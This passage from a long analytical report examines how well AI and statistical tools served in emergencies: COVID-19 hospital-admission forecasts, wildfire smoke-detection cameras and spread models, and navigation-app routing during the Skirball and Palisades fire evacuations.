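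At state level, only seven of 22 teams beat a baseline that repeated the latest week's number with a wide range around it. In the last case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, the reported numbers fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts because of these repeated failures.

Hospitals plan for admissions, however, and admission forecasts have a separate track record. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who include the Hub's leaders, compared the ensemble's results for all three outcomes in September 2021.

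| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, one week ahead | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Coverage at longer horizons | below 80% at 3 and 4 weeks | lower than at one week | 88% at 4 weeks |
| Sustained periods with coverage below 50% | yes | yes | no |
| Advantage over the baseline at longer horizons | smaller | smaller | larger |
| Longest forecast kept in the official ensemble | 1 week | 14 days | 4 weeks |

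The Hub dropped admissions forecasts for 15 to 28 days ahead that month. Reich and colleagues explain that they wanted to publish only forecasts that had never gone more than three consecutive weeks with coverage below 50%. They chose this informal rule after looking at the results. The change left US hospitals with up to two weeks' notice from the official ensemble, a week less than the NHS planners wanted.

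Hospital admissions are probably harder to forecast than deaths because they come sooner after infection, whereas people who die of COVID-19 have often appeared in the case counts weeks earlier. Someone who enters hospital next week is probably infected already, but many of those who will enter in four weeks are not, so a longer forecast also has to predict new infections.

*Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* studied individual English hospital trusts between September 2020 and April 2021. Models that used case counts generally forecast admissions better than models that used only past admissions. But the case-based models could do worse than a simple trend when they relied on real-time forecasts of future cases.

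### How a good average hides the turning points

The case forecasts had about 90% coverage one week ahead over the whole period, but under 50% in November 2020. Both figures can be correct. For example, if coverage is 95% in 54 weeks and 45% in another six, the average over the 60 weeks is 90%.

In most weeks an epidemic follows roughly the same trend as before, so a model that extends the trend will do well, but a planner can extend it without a model. Forecasts are most valuable when admissions are about to start rising or falling. There are few such weeks, so they have little effect on a model's average accuracy.

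A planner who prepares for the top of a 95% interval expects to run short about one week in 40. If only half of the intervals contain the actual number of admissions, and nearly all the misses are above the range because a wave is growing, the hospital will run short about every second week. Forecasts can also miss a downturn, as the Hub's case forecasts did when cases fell sharply in January 2021. A hospital that relied on a similar admissions forecast might keep postponing operations after the danger had passed.

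The ensemble failed for several weeks in a row and in more than one wave, which suggests to Reich and colleagues that its intervals were systematically too narrow. That seems right, because occasional bad luck would not keep returning whenever the epidemic changed direction. They acknowledge that picking out the worst weeks afterwards may seem unfair. Even a perfect forecaster's 95% intervals miss 5% of the time, and the misses tend to fall in unusual weeks. States also rise and fall together, so misses in 40 states in one week may reflect a single surprise.

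### Variants, late reports and changed behaviour

A new variant can make an epidemic grow faster than recent data would suggest. One of the Hub's models, Karlen-pypm, used data on which variants were circulating and forecast several rises fairly well, but then often predicted far too many cases near the peak. Reich's team also tried adding signals from digital surveillance. These improved forecasts modestly, mostly when cases were stable, and often stopped helping when cases rose quickly.

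Because of late reporting, forecasters do not know exactly how many people are ill today. Health departments may also revise their figures after a team has submitted its forecast. These revisions do not seem to explain most of the case forecasts' errors, since leaving out the weeks with revised counts hardly changed the results.

People also respond to forecasts. The CDC says that case forecasts helped guide the timing and strictness of public health measures, and California used forecasts in decisions about stay-at-home orders and mask mandates. These responses can make a useful forecast look too high afterwards, but they are a poor explanation for the forecasts that were too low while waves were growing.

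### Which model does best depends on the stage

California's public health department collected several groups' forecasts of how many COVID-19 patients would be in hospital in each county. Over the year from February 2021, no model was best everywhere. During the Alpha wave, a model called LEMMA ranked highest in 20 of 55 counties and the department's ensemble in 17. During Omicron, the ensemble ranked highest in 22 and a simple growth model in 20. These rankings counted missing forecasts against a model. When researchers compared models in pairs, using only cases where both had made a forecast, LEMMA and another model beat the ensemble overall.

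Most models predicted too few patients during Omicron, with occasional large overestimates. Fewer forecasts were available, and some groups had paused theirs to adjust for new variants. Smaller counties also had fewer forecasts and larger errors relative to their hospital capacity. The comparison used only each model's central forecast because the groups published different ranges, so it did not measure how often actual patient numbers fell within those ranges.

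A single pandemic offers few independent waves to learn from, so Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2025) simulated 324 epidemics for *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. The simulations varied disease characteristics and patterns of movement, including lockdowns. Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead. The researchers grouped the results by the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects.

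Each of the 14 models was the best at some point and the worst at another. A statistical model that used recent hospital numbers, infections and movements had an average rank of 2.6 when the reproduction number was between 1.2 and 3. Its average rank worsened to 6.3 when the reproduction number was between 0.5 and 0.8, and six other models did better. A transmission model that also used movement data was the best when the reproduction number was below 0.5, but seven others beat it when transmission was high. Rankings don't measure the size of errors, so the top model in a growing epidemic could still have made large ones.

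Béchade and colleagues used the pattern to build an ensemble that changes its weights with the reproduction number. It did slightly better than the simple median. On Swedish data from 2020, its average weighted interval score was 73.8, against 77.4 for the median. The gain is small for the added complexity. Forecasters also have to estimate the reproduction number from recent reports, and this is likely to be hardest just as the epidemic changes direction.

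Disagreement between the models may be more useful because a planner can see it before the outcome is known. In simulations, the median forecast was usually accurate when the forecasts were close together, but its error could be small or large when they were far apart. The simulations assumed complete data with no delays and included no machine-learning models. Agreement can be misleading if all the teams make the same mistake, such as using data that leave out part of the population.

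### Whether an imperfect forecast is still useful

Hospitals have to plan even without a good forecast. The Hub's ensemble beat the no-change baseline on average for cases, admissions and deaths at every horizon, including those the Hub later dropped. Its case forecasts also beat the baseline on average in both growing and shrinking phases. In the English study, every model beat the assumption of no change in almost all situations.

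A planner who assumes next week will be like this one is making the same forecast as the baseline. The Hub's evaluations did not score planners' own guesses, which could draw on local knowledge such as an outbreak in a nearby nursing home. Still, the comparison with the baseline is a good argument for using the ensemble's central forecast when the alternative is to assume no change.

The argument is weaker for the ensemble's intervals. An overconfident forecast may lead a planner to cut a large reserve that they might have kept if they had no forecast and were unsure what would happen. When cases were rising or falling, the baseline beat many individual teams only because its range was so wide. Lopez and colleagues recommend using case forecasts alongside a broad set of other indicators. For hospitals, one such indicator is the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, which typically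 changes one to two weeks before admissions do.

### The CDC's forecasts in 2026

The CDC still publishes admissions forecasts. On October 16, 2026, its *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 3,600 new COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US for the week ending October 24, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800. The ensemble combined 13 forecasts from 12 groups. The latest hospital data were for the week ending October 10, and in 31 states fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete figures. The models' historical data also have a gap from April to November 2024, when reporting was not mandatory.

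The CDC warns that the COVID-19 ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes, and flu forecasts have had a similar problem. According to the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), flu forecasts had again become less accurate that season when admissions were changing quickly. The flu ensemble drew on 37 forecasts from 29 groups, so having more models had not solved the problem.

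The CDC also publishes a seasonal outlook based on expert judgement. In August 2025, it expected the combined peak in hospitalisations from COVID-19, flu and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) to be within 20% of the previous season's. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak was within this range, but the individual diseases did not behave as the experts had expected. A correct total is less helpful to a children's ward, which needs to know how many of the patients will have RSV.

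### The NHS tool for forecasting emergency demand

NHS England began developing its A&E Demand Forecasting Tool with the company Faculty in April 2021 and has run it alone since April 2023. NHS England calls it an AI tool. It uses past admissions, weather and public holidays to forecast each hospital trust's daily emergency admissions, by age group, up to three weeks ahead. It covers all emergency admissions through A&E, whereas the Hub forecasts one disease. Since late 2024, the NHS tool has also forecast how many people will attend A&E.

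The evidence for the forecasting tool's accuracy is a developer's claim. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* states that the tool is about twice as accurate as a "baseline comparison model", without naming the baseline, the measure of accuracy or the test period. These details matter because much of the ordinary variation in A&E demand is regular. A tool that accounts for Mondays, cold weather and bank holidays could easily beat a crude baseline over a normal year and still fail when a new virus arrives.

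The tool is now open to every NHS trust in England. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) reported 170 active users a month across 50 organisations. Those users can compare old forecasts with the admissions that followed. This check is useful, but a run of good results offers limited reassurance, because the Hub's longer forecasts also looked accurate for months before they failed. A hospital would learn more by checking the forecasts it received just before its sharpest rises in admissions.

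## Wildfire detection, spread prediction and coordination

A fire in strong wind can reach houses within hours, whereas a hospital surge builds over weeks. Fire agencies use AI mainly to detect smoke and predict where a fire will spread, while people confirm the fire, send crews and order evacuations. Researchers have tested detection and spread models separately, mostly on recorded images and past fires. They know much less about how detection, prediction and human response work together on a day with extreme wind or many fires at once.

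### From a camera image to a fire engine

ALERTCalifornia, a programme of the University of California San Diego, has more than 1,200 cameras on peaks, towers and buildings across the state. According to GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*, the cameras turn full circle every two minutes, day and night, taking 12 photos each time. Software from DigitalPath looks for smoke in the images and alerts CAL FIRE, the state fire agency. When CAL FIRE announced a trial of the software in 2023, it said the machine-learned model could accurately tell smoke from other airborne particles, but it gave no accuracy figures.

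At 2:33 a.m. on July 6, 2025, the system sent an alert about a fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. Staff at CAL FIRE's command centre in Grass Valley checked the alert and sent engines, and the crews put the fire out before it spread beyond 30 by 30 feet.

Every step worked, and at that hour a caller might not have noticed the fire for a long time. But the fire went out before anyone had to predict its spread or consider an evacuation, so it tested only the early steps. One success also can't show how often the software misses similar fires.

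### What 3,600 detected fires can show

Phillip SeLegue of CAL FIRE told SecurityInfoWatch that the system alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before any 911 report. This is decent evidence that the cameras often detect fires before callers report them. The system's sensitivity, the share of fires it detects, can't be calculated without the number it missed. It would be 90% if the system missed 400 fires and 45% if it missed 4,400. The share of alerts that were correct is also unknown without a count of false alerts.

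CAL FIRE's figures for 2024 come closer to a detection rate. GovTech reports that the agency had 7,553 wildfires in its area that year and that the cameras detected 1,668 of them, or 22%. They detected 636 of these before anyone called 911, which is 38% of the detected fires and 8% of all the fires. When the cameras missed a fire, they may have had no view of it or the software may have failed to recognise smoke in the image, and the 22% doesn't separate these causes. The percentage may also be inexact. In *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (Heydenfeldt, 2025), SeLegue describes the 1,668 fires as statewide, so some may have been outside CAL FIRE's area.

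The count more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Better software, extra cameras, more fires or a different way of counting could explain the increase.

The best public figure on false alerts is from the 2023 pilot in six command centres. In nearly two months, the system alerted CAL FIRE to 128 incidents before anyone called 911, and the agency confirmed 77 of them, or 60%, as fires (Los Angeles Times (2023)). The 60% may not measure the software alone, because somebody may have removed false alerts before the incidents were counted. According to Office of Governor Newsom's *As California Fires Worsen, Can AI Come to the Rescue?*, one battalion chief was woken by a text message saying that an anomaly "has been confirmed". The governor's office repeated the 77 fires in its summary but left out the 128 incidents.

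Figures from commercial systems also leave out the fires that the cameras missed. *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) reports two such figures for Pano AI, which sells cameras with round-the-clock monitoring for about $50,000 per camera a year. The company says it detected 725 US wildfires in 2025, and a meteorologist at one of its customers, an Arizona utility, said the technology alerts them about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average.

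### Independent measurements

Researchers outside ALERTCalifornia do not seem to have published a count of its missed fires or false alerts. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) estimates how many fires the cameras could have seen. Of 817 fires that started in 2024, 49.8% were within 10 km of a camera and 92.8% within 32 km. These are upper limits because the calculation assumes that a camera detects every fire within its radius. The paper argues for drones as an alternative, but this assumption favours the cameras.

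*AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on camera images of 17 fires from January to September 2026. The models found smoke in 51% to 64% of the images that contained it, and in 55% to 74% when they were also given an earlier image of the same view. They wrongly reported smoke in at most 2.4% of smoke-free images without the earlier image and at most 6% with it.

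ALERTCalifornia does not use these models, and specialised software may do much better. The test also left out images taken within three minutes of the smoke becoming visible, when an alert would be most valuable and the smoke is probably faintest. With a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, a network that checks a million clear images a day would produce 24,000 false alerts daily, although that rate looks low in a test with similar numbers of smoky and clear images.

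### Confusing images and hidden fires

ALERTCalifornia's software can mistake dust storms and clouds for smoke, and its developers had to teach it to ignore steam from the Geysers geothermal fields in Sonoma County. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports similar false alarms from other detectors, set off by a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. Some came from small spots near the horizon in hillside camera images, and the researchers could not tell whether a few of these were unlabelled smoke.

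The same study set the alarm thresholds of two detectors to catch 95% of all images with fire or smoke. The detectors caught over 99% of images with both, but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. The images with both raised the overall rate, so it overstates how well the detectors catch smoke alone. This matters for early warning because smoke is often visible on a distant camera before flames are.

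Developers can reduce false alarms, but the detector then usually misses more fires or takes longer to confirm them. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a general fire detector that filters its detections by colour, confidence and size. On single images, the filters cut the false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but sensitivity fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. Requiring the signs of fire to persist worked much better on video. False alarms fell from 52% of harmless clips to 4%, and the system still detected 23 of 24 fires. This result is encouraging, but the test included only 24 fire clips, and a camera that returns to the same view only every two minutes needs longer to confirm that smoke persists.

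Detection software can't help when the smoke is out of the cameras' sight. Craig Clements, who directs the Fire Weather Lab at San Jose State University, told GovTech that the cameras cannot see through mountains or spot a fire at the bottom of a canyon. They also add less in cities, where residents with phones report fires almost immediately. A camera that spots a city fire a few seconds after the first caller has worked correctly but saved no time. The benefit therefore depends on where a fire starts, which a statewide total doesn't show.

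### How one dusty day can multiply false alerts

Suppose a camera network produces 1.2 million views a day, 10 of which show a real fire, and the software detects all 10. The table compares two false-alarm rates.

| | One false alert per 100,000 views | One false alert per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Real fires detected | 10 | 10 |
| False alerts | 12 | 120 |
| Total alerts | 22 | 130 |
| Positive predictive value | 45% | 8% |
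| Specificity | 99.999% | 99.99% |

An ordinary image test could not distinguish these two detectors. The test set for the general fire detector had 2,005 images without fire or smoke. Even the worse detector in the table would be expected to make only 0.2 false alarms on that many images, so both would probably score perfectly. A perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about one in 670, which would still allow about 1,800 false alerts a day.

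Bad weather could move the network from the left column to the right without any change to the software. Suppose dust appears in 1% of the day's views, or 12,000, and the software mistakes 0.9% of these for smoke. That adds 108 false alerts to the usual 12, even though the software is still right about more than 99% of the dusty views. With 10 such days a year, the average would rise to only about 15 false alerts a day, so the problem would not show up in an annual report.

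The real number of false alarms could be larger, because ALERTCalifornia's cameras would take about 10 million photos a day if they all turned continuously. Some stay fixed on one area, however. A live camera also photographs the same hillside repeatedly, which should make false alarms rarer than on a varied set of test images.

### Does human confirmation solve the problem?

SeLegue says that trained staff review every alert. Neal Driscoll, who founded ALERTCalifornia, says this keeps false positives low and helps the software improve. The agencies have a good case, because checking a false alert takes a person a few minutes and can save a fire engine a wasted trip. Staff can also compare views from two cameras to locate the smoke. People also raise false alarms. In Santa Barbara County, someone reported a boat on fire off the coast, and fire staff used the cameras to confirm that it was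 thick sea fog, which the AI had not flagged.

The alert workload also looks manageable on average. If each check takes two minutes, the 130 alerts in the example take 4 hours and 20 minutes in total. Spread evenly across CAL FIRE's 21 command centres, the alerts come to about six per centre a day.

But a dust storm does not affect all 21 centres equally. If the 108 extra alerts reached one centre over six hours, one would arrive every 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and checking them would take up 60% of one person's time. Dust also tends to come with wind, which can spread fires, so the same centre might be handling dangerous fires at the same time. Patrick Roberts, a RAND researcher, told Pineda and Peterson that false alarms can take a lot of time and attention. The California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program* lists less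 fatigue for the staff who watch for fires among the benefits of the software, but a day like this could make them more tired.

Human reviewers can filter out false alarms, but they will not see a fire that the software never flagged, and they may dismiss faint smoke as fog. To measure these errors, CAL FIRE could have staff check a random sample of unflagged images and record how often reviewers reject an alert that later proves to be a fire. It could also publish how many alerts each centre receives on its busiest days.

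It is harder to show that earlier alerts lead to smaller fires, because many small fires would probably have stayed small anyway. CAL FIRE staff say the programme's success lies in the fires the public never hears about, and the Auburn fire is a plausible example. A fair test would compare fires that cameras detected first with fires that callers reported first, in similar weather and vegetation and at similar distances from a fire station.

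### How learned spread models work

Once crews are on their way, commanders need to know where the fire is heading. Older tools such as FARSITE simulate the physics of fire, while newer ones use machine learning to find patterns in satellite records of past fires.

Ettahri, Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026), in *DailyWildfireCAN*, built a data set from 2,440 Canadian fires that each burned more than 500 hectares between 2017 and 2024. They divided the land into cells 90 metres wide. Let $C_t(i,j)$ be 1 if the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ has burned by day $t$, and 0 otherwise. The model has to predict

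$$Y_{t+1}(i,j)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C_t(i,j)=0 \text{ and } C_{t+1}(i,j)=1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

which marks the cells that burn for the first time on the next day. Its inputs include the area already burned, weather, slope, vegetation and satellite images. The model gives each cell a probability of burning, and training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the past fires more closely.

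Most cells don't burn on any given day, so a model that always predicts no growth would be right about nearly every cell. Ettahri's team therefore used the area under the precision–recall curve, which isn't raised by cells that are easy to rule out. This measure is similar to the average precision reported for the hospital models, and a perfect score is 1. The table compares the best learned model with a simple rule that expands the fire by one cell in every direction.

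| Test fires | Best learned model | Simple expansion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen year, familiar regions | 0.352 | 0.164 |
| Familiar years, unseen regions | 0.306 | 0.127 |
| Unseen year and unseen regions | 0.259 | 0.144 |

The learned model beat the simple rule in all three tests, but its lead shrank. From the top row to the bottom, the model's score fell by 26% and the rule's by 12%. This suggests that some of what the model had learned did not carry over, in addition to the fires being harder to predict. The comparison is rough, because the rule ran on a slightly larger set of fires and the model's hardest test covered only 52. In that test, the model marked about 30% of the cells that burned, and about 30% of the cells it marked did burn.

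Some of the model's errors are small, since its predicted fire edge matched the real one better when the researchers allowed errors of up to 270 metres. But its F1 score fell from 0.530 within 90 metres of the existing fire to 0.165 beyond 360 metres, so the predictions that matter to a town some distance from the fire are the least reliable.

Other fire records show a similar loss. *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* (Guillen, Zanca and Barriere, 2026) covers 1,194 fires from the US, South America and southern Europe, many of them smaller and shorter than those in earlier data sets. A model reached an average precision of 0.354 on these fires when trained on the same collection, but 0.238 when trained on mostly large US fires. Leaving South America out of training lowered the score there from 0.364 to 0.206. Leaving out southern Europe lowered the score there much less, from 0.279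 to 0.243, so an unfamiliar region does not always cause a large drop.

Some studies test a learned model against a simulator instead of real fires. *Probabilistic Wildfire Spread Prediction Using an Autoregressive Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2025) reports "strong generalization capability" to unseen wildfires, but it compares the model's predictions with a fire simulated by FARSITE. The learned model took 0.8 seconds and FARSITE took 38, a difference that would help a commander compare many possible wind conditions. But the result shows only that the model can imitate FARSITE, including any mistakes in its simulations.

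### What the fire records leave out

The Canadian benchmark gives its models weather data only up to the day of the prediction, so they cannot account for wind that strengthens the next day. Guillen's team measured how much future weather data improves predictions. For predictions three days ahead, their model scored 0.274 with the weather that occurred, 0.236 with a weather forecast and 0.154 with the weather held constant.

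Neither data set records where crews, aircraft or bulldozers were working. If firefighters stopped a fire at a road, the data show only that the fire stopped there. A model may learn from this that roads stop fires, which would be dangerous on a day when there are too few crews to hold the road. Forecasts also create a feedback effect, since a good forecast can appear wrong if crews respond to it and stop the fire where it predicted spread.

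Wind can carry embers far ahead of a fire and start new fires. The records may contain the resulting burned areas but not the embers' paths, and a daily map may not show the order in which places burned. The worst predictions in Guillen and colleagues' tests were mostly for fragmented fires with separate or newly burning patches. Embers are one possible cause, although the study did not test this.

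Fire also spreads from house to house, depending on building materials, the gaps between houses and whether embers can get inside. The Canadian data have a single land-cover class for built-up land and a general index of human influence, but no details of individual buildings. A model trained on remote forest fires has little data from which to learn how fire spreads between houses.

### The January 2025 fires in Los Angeles

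The Palisades fire involved most of these gaps. It started on January 7, 2025, and moved from shrubland into dense housing. According to *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss* (2026), the area had received only 5.5 mm of rain from October to December 2024, compared with a median of 111 mm for those months since 1980.

The same study found that the area's average wind speed reached only 7.8 metres per second, a moderate breeze, in ERA5-Land, a coarse reconstruction of past weather that the Canadian benchmark also uses. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) describes the winds as hurricane-force, which means at least 33 metres per second. The two figures are not directly comparable, because averaging over a large area smooths out short gusts and stronger winds on exposed ridges. But those gusts can drive a fire, and a model that receives only the average cannot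 account for them.

At least one operational wildfire forecast has reportedly failed. *Leveraging Cellular Automata for Real-Time Wildfire Spread Modeling in California* (2025) cites a June 2025 Reuters article headlined "Los Angeles wildfires were 10 times bigger than utility's AI forecast". That comparison alone doesn't show whether the error came from the wind data, the treatment of houses, the assumed firefighting or the length of time the forecast covered. Comparing areas also exaggerates errors in distance, because a fire that spreads about 3.2 times as far as predicted in every direction covers 10 times the predicted area. Researchers could rerun the model with the measured winds to see how much of the error remains.

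### From a correct alert to an agreed response

Even a correct detection and a good forecast leave the main decisions open. Roberts points out that someone still has to decide whether to send help at once, where to send it and whether to evacuate. These decisions can require different levels of confidence. Let $p$ be the probability that a fire will reach a neighbourhood, $C$ the cost of acting and $L$ the loss that acting would prevent if the fire arrives. An agency that wants to minimise its expected losses should act when

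$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose sending more crews costs 1 unit and evacuating costs 20, and either would prevent a loss of 100. The agency should send crews if the probability of that loss is above 1%, but evacuate only if it is above 20%. At 10%, it should send crews but not yet evacuate. A second agency that values the possible loss of life at 400 units would evacuate above 5%. The two agencies can therefore disagree about whether to evacuate even when they have the same accurate forecast, and a better spread model would not resolve that disagreement.

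AI products offer limited help with this. Wildfire was the best-served individual hazard in the RAND market survey by Jensen and colleagues, but there is a shortage of products for coordination between organisations, as mentioned earlier. Although incident coordination and decision support was the survey's second-largest category, many products in it were general-purpose platforms or had coordination only as a secondary function. For evacuations and other protective action, the researchers found AI mostly in the modelling that informs a decision, while people or fixed rules still handled the orders.

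Shared information is still useful. ALERTCalifornia gives CAL FIRE, the US Forest Service, local agencies and utilities access to the same camera images, so they can agree on whether there is smoke. But they may use different spread forecasts, have different legal powers and want the same aircraft in different places.

Delays at this stage can matter more than a few minutes gained in detection. In the Eaton fire, which started on the same day as the Palisades fire, 15 people died in an area that received its first evacuation order more than nine hours after ignition. Detection counts and spread scores don't include the time from confirming a fire to each decision, or how often agencies act on conflicting maps. An exercise with all the agencies involved could measure both.

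## Evacuation routing when roads and drivers stop behaving normally

On the morning of December 6, 2017, the Skirball fire shut part of Interstate 405, a major freeway through the hills of west Los Angeles, and thousands of drivers looked for another way across. Some posted on Twitter that navigation apps, including Google's Waze, had directed them towards the flames. Waze's routing method is proprietary, so outsiders can't say how much of it is machine-learned. Finding the quickest path through a road network is a fixed calculation that needs no learning.

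### The complaints about Waze and the company's reply

In the best-documented case, a USA Today reporter asked Waze that morning for a route to the Getty Center museum that avoided the closed freeway. According to the newspaper's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017), the app suggested back streets through Bel Air and gave no sign of a fire. A police officer was stopping drivers at the entrance to the neighbourhood because the road led into the burning area. Drivers' own posts are harder to check, including one from a driver who wrote that Waze had offered to save him eight minutes by taking him through a wildfire.

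Reports differ on how strongly police warned drivers about navigation apps. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) reports that the Los Angeles Police Department told drivers not to use the apps to find their way out of a fire zone. Carrier Management reports that a police spokesman said drivers should be cautious with the apps near the fires and obey all road blocks.

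City councilman Paul Koretz introduced a motion on the subject that Friday. MyNewsLA reports that he told City News Service that phones had steered drivers into danger on unfamiliar streets. He added that these drivers congested streets that officials were trying to clear for residents and fire engines, and that a simple change to the apps' code could prevent it.

Waze replied that the fires were moving so fast that it struggled to keep track of them. On Thursday it said its map showed about 150 closed road segments, although USA Today reported about 110 that day. Inverse's *California Fires* (2017) put the number at about 443 by Friday afternoon. Waze said it believed the process had worked as efficiently as it could.

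These accounts make it fairly certain that apps sent some drivers towards the fire. They don't show how many, and none reports that a misdirected driver was hurt.

In effect, the app had been tested by working well on ordinary days. Waze told USA Today that it would normally mark such neighbourhoods as off limits within an hour or two. That is fast enough for roadworks that last a week, but a wind-driven fire can cross several streets in that time. The city's transportation department also checked each closure several times, starting with officers in the field, before passing it to Waze. These checks keep false closures off the map, which is sensible on most days. LAist also reports that nobody sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone.

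### Why an empty road looks fast

Traffic planners often estimate travel time with a textbook formula,

$$t=t_0\left(1+0.15\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^4\right),$$

where $t$ is the time a trip along the road takes, $t_0$ is the time it takes when the road is empty, $v$ is the number of vehicles per hour that want to use the road and $c$ is the number per hour it can carry.

Suppose a freeway trip takes 10 minutes on an empty road, and demand is 1.6 times what the freeway can carry. The formula gives a travel time of about 19.8 minutes. A side road through the hills takes 14 minutes and is empty because its residents have fled. A router that minimises travel time will choose the side road, even if that road runs through the fire. This example only illustrates the mechanism and isn't Waze's own algorithm.

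Light traffic usually means that a road is free to use, but during an evacuation it can mean that the road is too dangerous to use. This change in what the same input means is called concept shift, and a more accurate count of vehicles would not correct it. The router would also keep sending people to the side road for some time. If the freeway stayed as crowded, the side road would have to carry about 1.29 times its capacity before it took as long as the freeway. This is consistent with Koretz's complaint about congestion on streets that officials wanted clear.

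Koretz was partly right about the code. In the example, adding a six-minute penalty to every road near a fire would change the app's choice, since the side road would then count as 20 minutes, against 19.8 for the freeway. But the freeway was closed on December 6, so a small penalty might still leave the burning street as the best remaining route. The app has to remove the street from the map, which is easy to program once somebody has supplied its location.

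Drivers supply much of Waze's information, so it gets no reports from a road without drivers. One user complained on Twitter that he knew the freeway was closed but could not report it because he was not in the area.

### What evacuation simulators assume

Planners can simulate traffic to estimate how long a town would take to evacuate. The usual simulators follow rules their builders wrote, though some of the numbers come from past evacuations. *Effects of Data Resolution and Human Behavior on Large Scale Evacuation Simulations* (2015) lists the main choices a modeller has to represent: when people leave, which shelter they head for and which route they take. The modeller also has to decide how many people will follow instructions. Surveys after hurricanes had found that evacuees changed their route, or were willing to, when they got live traffic information. In the study's simulations of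 Alexandria, Virginia, the common practice of grouping residents into large traffic zones underestimated travel times.

Modellers often assume that departures follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rush and a few stragglers. One common version, the Rayleigh distribution, gives the share of evacuees who have left by time $s$ as

$$F(s)=1-e^{-s^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the time at which departures are most frequent. At that moment, people are leaving at a rate of about $0.61/\sigma$ of the total per hour. If 6,000 vehicles leave and the rush comes after two hours, at most about 1,820 vehicles an hour enter the road. If it comes after one hour, the peak is about 3,640. A road that can carry 3,000 an hour would have no queue in the first case and a growing one in the second, so a simulation's result can depend heavily on a single assumed number.

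In the fastest evacuations, everyone is ready to leave at once, and only the road's capacity determines how long the evacuation takes. The table assumes each open lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour.

| | Vehicles | Open lanes | Hours to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 6,000 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 30% more vehicles | 7,800 | 2 | 2.6 |
| One lane blocked by abandoned cars | 6,000 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Both | 7,800 | 1 | 5.2 |

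The extra vehicles could come from households that take two cars or from people who leave from outside the area ordered to evacuate, which planners call shadow evacuation. If the fire reaches the road after three hours, the plan has an hour to spare, but in the last row 3,300 vehicles would still be waiting to get out.

Simulators can also make traffic jams less severe than real ones. SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator, can "teleport" a vehicle that has been stuck for too long by taking it out of the jam and putting it back further along its route. *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas* (2020) cites the SUMO manual's explanation of this feature. Teleporting keeps one stuck vehicle from freezing the whole simulation, but in a real evacuation someone has to move the vehicle.

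Other planning models copy the road network once for each time step, so they can remove a road from the plan when the fire is expected to reach it. *Evacuation Planning on Time-Expanded Networks with Integrated Wildfire Information* (2024) uses this approach. Such a plan can avoid the mistake of December 2017, but it depends on the forecast of the fire's spread.

### Pacific Palisades: traffic jams before the order

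During the Palisades fire of January 7, 2025, traffic slowed before officials ordered an evacuation, so a simulation that starts with the order would have started too late. INRIX's *Learning from the Palisades Fire* summarises an analysis by University of Maryland researchers, who used traffic data that INRIX sells. Someone reported the fire at about 10:30 a.m., and within half an hour eastbound traffic on parts of Sunset Boulevard had begun to slow. By 11:45 it was moving at 8 miles per hour.

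The evacuation order came at 12:07 p.m. By then, so many people had already fled on their own that traffic was gridlocked, according to an Associated Press investigation reported in PBS's *Homes were burning and roads jammed before evacuation order for Palisades Fire*. In simulator terms, these people were leaving from outside the ordered zone, because no ordered zone existed yet.

Route choice seems to have mattered more than the total number of cars. Between noon and 1 p.m., 59% more vehicles than normal left the Palisades, and 43% of them tried to leave by Sunset Boulevard, compared with 26% on a typical day. That put about 2.6 times the usual traffic on Sunset. If drivers had chosen their routes in the usual proportions, traffic there would have risen by only 59%, although the fire may have ruled out some of the other roads.

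Drivers then began to abandon their cars. The Los Angeles Times article *Palisades residents face traffic gridlock, panic as fire blazes through community* (2025) describes bulldozers pushing about 30 vehicles aside on Palisades Drive and Sunset Boulevard to let fire crews in and other people out. Directions from police were sometimes unreliable. In KQED's *As LA Fires Rage, Harrowing Evacuations Play Out on Traffic-Choked Roads* (2025), one woman said that officers sent her west and that first responders turned her back east about half a mile later. Her trip to South Pasadena took eight hours.

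At 3:15 p.m., the western part of Sunset Boulevard stopped producing speed data because traffic was too slow. A routing system that depends on data from moving vehicles could therefore lose it on both empty and gridlocked roads. It would need another source, such as a camera or a police report, to tell them apart.

PBS reports that nearly all residents of Pacific Palisades still reached safety. Simulators usually measure the time needed to clear the area, but a long evacuation time does not necessarily mean many deaths, because people can get out on foot and the fire may not reach the queued cars.

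### What phone data can show about who left

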